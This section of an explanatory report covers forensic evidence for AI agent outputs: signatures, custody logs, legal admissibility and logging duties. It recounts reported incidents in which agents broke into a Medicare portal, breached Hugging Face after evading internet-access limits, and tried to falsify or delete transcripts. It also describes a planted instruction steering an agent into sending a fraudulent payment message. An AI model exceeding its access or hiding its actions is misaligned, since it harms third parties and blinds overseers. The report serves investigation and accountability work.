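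The organisation affected by the Medicare incident took about as long to learn of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and for its response.

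Signatures could have helped Services Australia check OpenAI's later account, although here, too, they would not have revealed the incident sooner. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records and offered supporting material. If its runtime had signed each of the agent's requests at the time, Services Australia could have compared the signed list with its own server logs, and OpenAI could not have altered an entry after learning what the logs contained.

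In the third incident, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the breach first. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the breach without knowing who was responsible. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that the "mystery attacker" turned out to be two OpenAI models undergoing an internal security test. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) dates the disclosure to 16 July and OpenAI's identification of its own agents to 20 July.

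Victims most want a signature in cases like this, where one is least likely to exist. The agents had got around the limits on their internet access, and an independent investigation cited by Brömme found attempts to falsify or delete transcripts of agents' actions. A runtime that signs only what leaves through its approved tools would not have signed any attack traffic sent another way.

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
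|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | 18 July | 19 June | July |
| Who noticed first | Anthropic, on 28 September | OpenAI, by 12 August | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| When the victim could learn the source | 7 October | 11 September | 20 July |
| Delay | 81 days | 84 days | 4 days after the disclosure |

Most of the delay in the first two cases came before anyone at the deployer had noticed a problem, so better monitoring would have reduced it more than better signatures would have. Goli gives the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained an incident in its own testing within an hour because its monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system.

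### Getting a deployer to search its records

A signed record helps a victim only if it travels with the output or the deployer is willing to search for it. Searching without a signed record can be laborious and miss incidents, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's review of those found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

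Looking up a known message by its hash is much easier. If each of those transcripts contained ten outgoing messages, an index of their SHA-256 hashes would take up

$$481 \times 10^{6} \times 10 \times 32 \text{ bytes} \approx 154 \text{ GB},$$

which fits on a laptop. With the index in sorted order, a program could find one hash, or establish that it was absent, in about 32 comparisons. But this only works for someone who already has the exact text. Anthropic was looking for incidents that nobody had reported, and no index of hashes would have pointed to them.

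Company B could offer such a lookup to anyone who reports a harmful message, and return the signed record if there is one. It should limit each person's searches, or outsiders could use the service to test guesses about other customers' short messages. If B refuses to search, an investigator should mention the refusal in the finding, though it proves nothing about B's guilt.

### Preserving the evidence

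Suppose the customer reports B's payment message on 5 November. Before opening any records, the investigator should write down the question, the period it covers, the records that could settle it and who wrote each one. Zhao recommends deciding all of this in advance, along with the rule for reaching a verdict. An investigator who reads the records first may unintentionally choose a question to suit them.

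The next job is to collect everything that a later reader would need to repeat the check:

| Item | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| The message as raw bytes, with its delivery data | A screenshot or a forwarded copy may no longer match the hash |
| The output record and signature, exactly as received | Reformatting can break the signature |
| B's public key and the registry entry for it | B may replace the key, and someone may later question whose it was |
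| The revocation list, with the date of the copy | A later list may contain a revocation that an earlier one didn't |
| Log proofs and timestamps | They limit when the record could have been made |
| The verifier program, its version and its settings | Two programs may write the same record in different canonical forms |

The investigator should also ask B to save the agent's inputs, configuration and model version before repairing anything. B will reasonably want to clear the agent's memory and fix the fault quickly, but clearing the memory removes evidence of what the agent had read. Requesting other companies' logs is just as urgent, because the messaging company has no stake in the dispute and may delete its server logs on a routine schedule.

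A custody log records who collected each item, from whom, when and how, and who handled it afterwards. The investigator should hash each file on receipt and write the hash in the log, so anyone can later confirm that the file hasn't changed. All analysis should use copies.

Times in the custody log should be in UTC. Information Age puts the Medicare intrusion at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, while Goli gives 18 June. Both can be right, because 4 a.m. in Canberra on 19 June was 6 p.m. UTC on 18 June. If a dispute depends on whether a message was sent before or after a key was stolen, mixing time zones could reverse the result.

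A second person should then repeat the whole check from the preserved files, preferably with software by a different author and a copy of B's key from another source. Using the same program again would repeat any bugs in it. If the two results differ, the most likely cause is a difference between the programs, which the investigator should resolve before drawing any conclusion about B.

The finished report needs protection too. Brömme suggests hashing verification reports and anchoring the hashes outside the organisation, as with the evidence itself. If the case reaches court three years later, the investigator can show that nobody has rewritten the report since.

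### Writing the finding

A conclusion should go no further than the records support. For one email in Zhao's invented case, a permission server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged sending the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. These three records were written separately and match on the recipient and the attachment's hash, so the auditor can conclude that this email complied with the firm's policy. They don't show whether the firm's other emails that month complied.

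For another email, the agent's log contains no approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao concludes that nobody can decide whether this email complied, and the finding should specify the missing record. That is more useful than writing only "inconclusive", because a reader will know what to look for if a backup turns up.

A finding on B's message might read as follows. The details are illustrative.

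> On 5 November 2026 the customer reported a payment message and exported the original from the messaging app. We hashed the text and found the same SHA-256 value in an output record that names Company B. The record's signature is valid under the key that the registry listed for Company B on 3 November, and the registry had not revoked that key when we last checked, on 20 November. A public log added the record at 09:26 UTC on 3 November, and the messaging company's server log shows that Company B's account sent the customer the same text at 09:25 UTC. Two people made these checks separately with different software and got the same results. We conclude that Company B's runtime very probably released this message to the customer. The main alternative is that somebody else used both Company B's signing key and its messaging account. We found no evidence of this, but we had to rely on Company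 B's own security logs. We have not determined why the agent produced the message, whether anybody at Company B knew about it, or whether Company A had authorised it. We make no finding on who should bear the loss.

Without the messaging company's log in paragraph 3, the investigator could still write that B's key had signed a hash of this text by 09:26, but would have much less evidence that the message was sent to this customer, or sent at all. Paragraph 5 gives the source of the remaining doubt, so B's critics can see what to challenge.

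If no hash had matched, the conclusion would read, "We found no record that matches the customer's copy. This does not establish whether Company B sent the message." Investigators will often feel pressure to write a stronger conclusion.

| Tempting conclusion | What the records might support |
|---|---|
| "Company B tried to defraud the customer" | B's runtime very probably released the message |
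| "An attacker took over B's agent" | The agent had read a page that contained the same account number and an instruction to send it |
| "The agent sent no other messages like this" | B handed over no other records like this, and the messaging company's log lists none |

### Legal weight in the EU and the United States

The EU's eIDAS Regulation distinguishes electronic signatures, which people make, from electronic seals, which organisations make. B's signature on an output record resembles a seal, because the signature identifies a company and no individual approves it. Under Article 35, a court may not reject a seal as evidence merely because it is electronic or isn't a "qualified" seal. If the seal is qualified, the court presumes that the sealed data is intact and its stated origin correct.

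To make qualified seals, B would need a certificate from a trust service provider with qualified status under EU law and would have to create the seals with a certified device. An ordinary Ed25519 key in B's runtime meets neither condition. The court could still consider B's record, but the customer would have to persuade the court with evidence like that in the model finding. If the record had a qualified seal, B would have to give the court a reason to doubt it, such as proof that somebody had misused the key.

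Even then, the presumption applies to the sealed data, so if that data is the output record, the customer still has to show that the reported message produces the hash in it. Article 41 of the regulation creates a similar presumption that the date and time in a qualified timestamp are accurate. B could therefore strengthen its records considerably by using a qualified timestamping service, even if it kept its ordinary signing key.

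US federal courts have no equivalent presumption for company seals. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim. This standard is fairly low, and the other side can still argue to the jury that the item is fake. One accepted way to meet the standard is to describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result, which suits checking a hash and a signature.

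Since December 2017, two additions to Rule 902 have allowed a written certification to replace a live witness. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which experts ordinarily authenticate by comparing hashes. The customer's expert could certify under this rule that the exported message is identical to the one on the customer's phone. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result.

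Rule 902(13) seems well suited to output records, but the person best qualified to certify B's runtime is probably an engineer at B, which makes the rule easier for B to use than for a customer who wants to use the records against B. The customer could instead offer the messaging company's log under Rule 902(13) and have an independent expert testify about B's signature. Rule 902(13), like Rule 902(14), also requires the party offering the record to notify the other side and give it a fair chance to challenge the certification. Certification settles only authenticity. The rule-makers' note on 902(13) gives the example of a certified spreadsheet whose contents an opponent may still challenge as unreliable.

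The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The court would have to apply the tests it uses for experts, including whether the method is reliable. The proposal was open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the normal timetable for federal rules, it could not take effect before 1 December 2027.

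Such a rule would probably matter little for a hash comparison, which involves no judgement and which any competent expert can repeat, but it could matter a good deal in determining why B's agent sent the message. If B offered a language model's analysis of its logs as proof that a web page had caused the message, and called no expert to defend the analysis, the customer would have a strong ground for objecting under Rule 707.

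### Authenticity, truth and liability

Most disputed purchases never reach a court, and companies need some way of deciding how much evidence is enough to settle one. RAILS, a specification for determining whether an agent has met its obligations, grades evidence into classes. No financially important settlement may rest on evidence below the minimum class set for that obligation, as de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues explain in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). The classes correspond roughly to these kinds of evidence:

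| Class | Kind of evidence | Example in B's case |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | A party's own account | B's statement that its agent sent only a delivery notice |
| SIGN | A party's signed statement | B's output record |
| WIT | An independent witness's record | A log from a gateway that an outside company runs |
| REC | A payment processor's record | The record of the customer's payment |

If A and B had agreed that any claim above €10,000 needed an independent witness, B's output record alone could not settle a claim for the customer's loss, even with a valid signature. This seems a sensible default, because B controls the software that signs. But a record's class doesn't reflect whether its contents help the party that signed it. If B produced a signed record of a harmless notice after the complaint, it would belong to the same class as B's record of the payment request, but would deserve more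 suspicion because it would help B.

Evidence in any of the four classes can be authentic and still contain a false statement. B's message said that the supplier had changed banks. All four classes of evidence could show that B sent the message and that the customer paid, even if the supplier had not changed banks. To find out whether it had, the investigator has to ask the supplier.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out a similar gap in agent payment protocols, which sign the purchase but not the decision that led to it. A signed order shows what an agent bought but not whether the purchase met the buyer's instructions, and the merchant's website often doesn't contain enough information to tell. The researchers could determine the full price, with all charges, at only 18 of the 330 online merchants they assessed.

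Even when everyone agrees on where an output came from, liability still has to be decided. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the passenger had kept a screenshot. The origin of the words wasn't in dispute. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. B's case would be harder to predict, because a criminal planted the instruction and company A chose B for the job. The signed record would help the customer to sue the right companies, but the court would decide liability from the contracts, the law and how careful each company had been.

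### Logging and reporting duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs and report incidents whether or not anyone sues. These duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. B's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk. After the Act's 2026 amendment, the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to Zhao.

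Under the Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system, so B could be both.

| Duty | Who has it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider | 12 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider and deployer | 19 and 26 |
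| Report a serious incident to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it | Provider | 73 |

None of these articles requires a signature or a hash. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim, so a provider might comply with an ordinary log that its own staff could edit. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark outputs as artificial in a machine-readable form, and signed metadata is one way to do this. But the mark is meant to show that AI made the content, and need not identify the deployer that released it.

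The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months might have had nothing left to search.

Article 73 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before the same dates. The 15 days are an outer limit, and the limit is shorter for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which is the closest the Act comes to a rule on preserving evidence.

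Article 73's 15-day deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so it does not limit how long discovery takes. Article 73 did not apply to either the Philadelphia or the Medicare incident, but Anthropic would have met the deadline, since it told the police nine days after finding the tip. OpenAI took at least 29 days and would have missed it. The 72 days before Anthropic found the tip would not have counted. Article 73 reports also go to the authorities, so the person harmed might never hear of them.

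Brömme summarises two other EU laws that have faster deadlines and may cover companies that the AI Act's high-risk rules don't. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and generally a final report within a month. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents, and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, within 24 hours and again within 72 hours.

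Tamper-evident records can help establish when a company became aware of an incident. If B's security team signs and timestamps its first note about the payment message, B or a regulator can later use the note to show whether B met the deadline. The records can't show whether an incident is reportable, and Brömme doesn't present them as a way to comply with any of these laws.

### Privacy and retention

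The messages that B stores for comparison with its records may be personal data, as may the web pages the agent read and the investigator's own files. Brömme recommends keeping such content in controlled storage and sending only hashes to outside logs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, except where someone needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. B could therefore delete routine messages after a fixed period and suspend deletion for any message in dispute. If B sends each customer the record along with the message, the customer can prove what arrived even after B has deleted its copy. After that deletion, though, B won't be able to help a customer who has only a screenshot.

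Nobody can delete an entry from an append-only public log, which is a problem if the entry is personal data, as a plain hash of a short, guessable message might be. If B mixed a secret random value into the hash, B and the customer could later delete that value and the message, and nobody could then connect the remaining entry with the customer.

Signatures also make stolen messages more damaging. If a thief publishes private correspondence between a customer and B's agent, the customer can plausibly deny unsigned text but not text with B's valid signature. In a 2020 post about email signatures, Matthew Green proposed that Google regularly publish its old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a valid signature on a stolen one would no longer show that it was authentic.

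B could do the same with its expired signing keys, but that would make every record without outside evidence of its date worthless. Records already in a public log would still convince both investigators and blackmailers. B can't make a message provable to an investigator but deniable to a blackmailer.

B could instead keep different evidence for different kinds of message. Brömme proposes matching the strength of the evidence to the risk, with individual anchoring for events such as data transfers and human approvals. B might sign and log every message about payments, orders or accounts, but keep no lasting proof of a conversation about a customer's health. Because B could use this freedom to leave out messages it expects to regret, it should publish the rule in advance, so that an investigator knows which messages ought to have a record.
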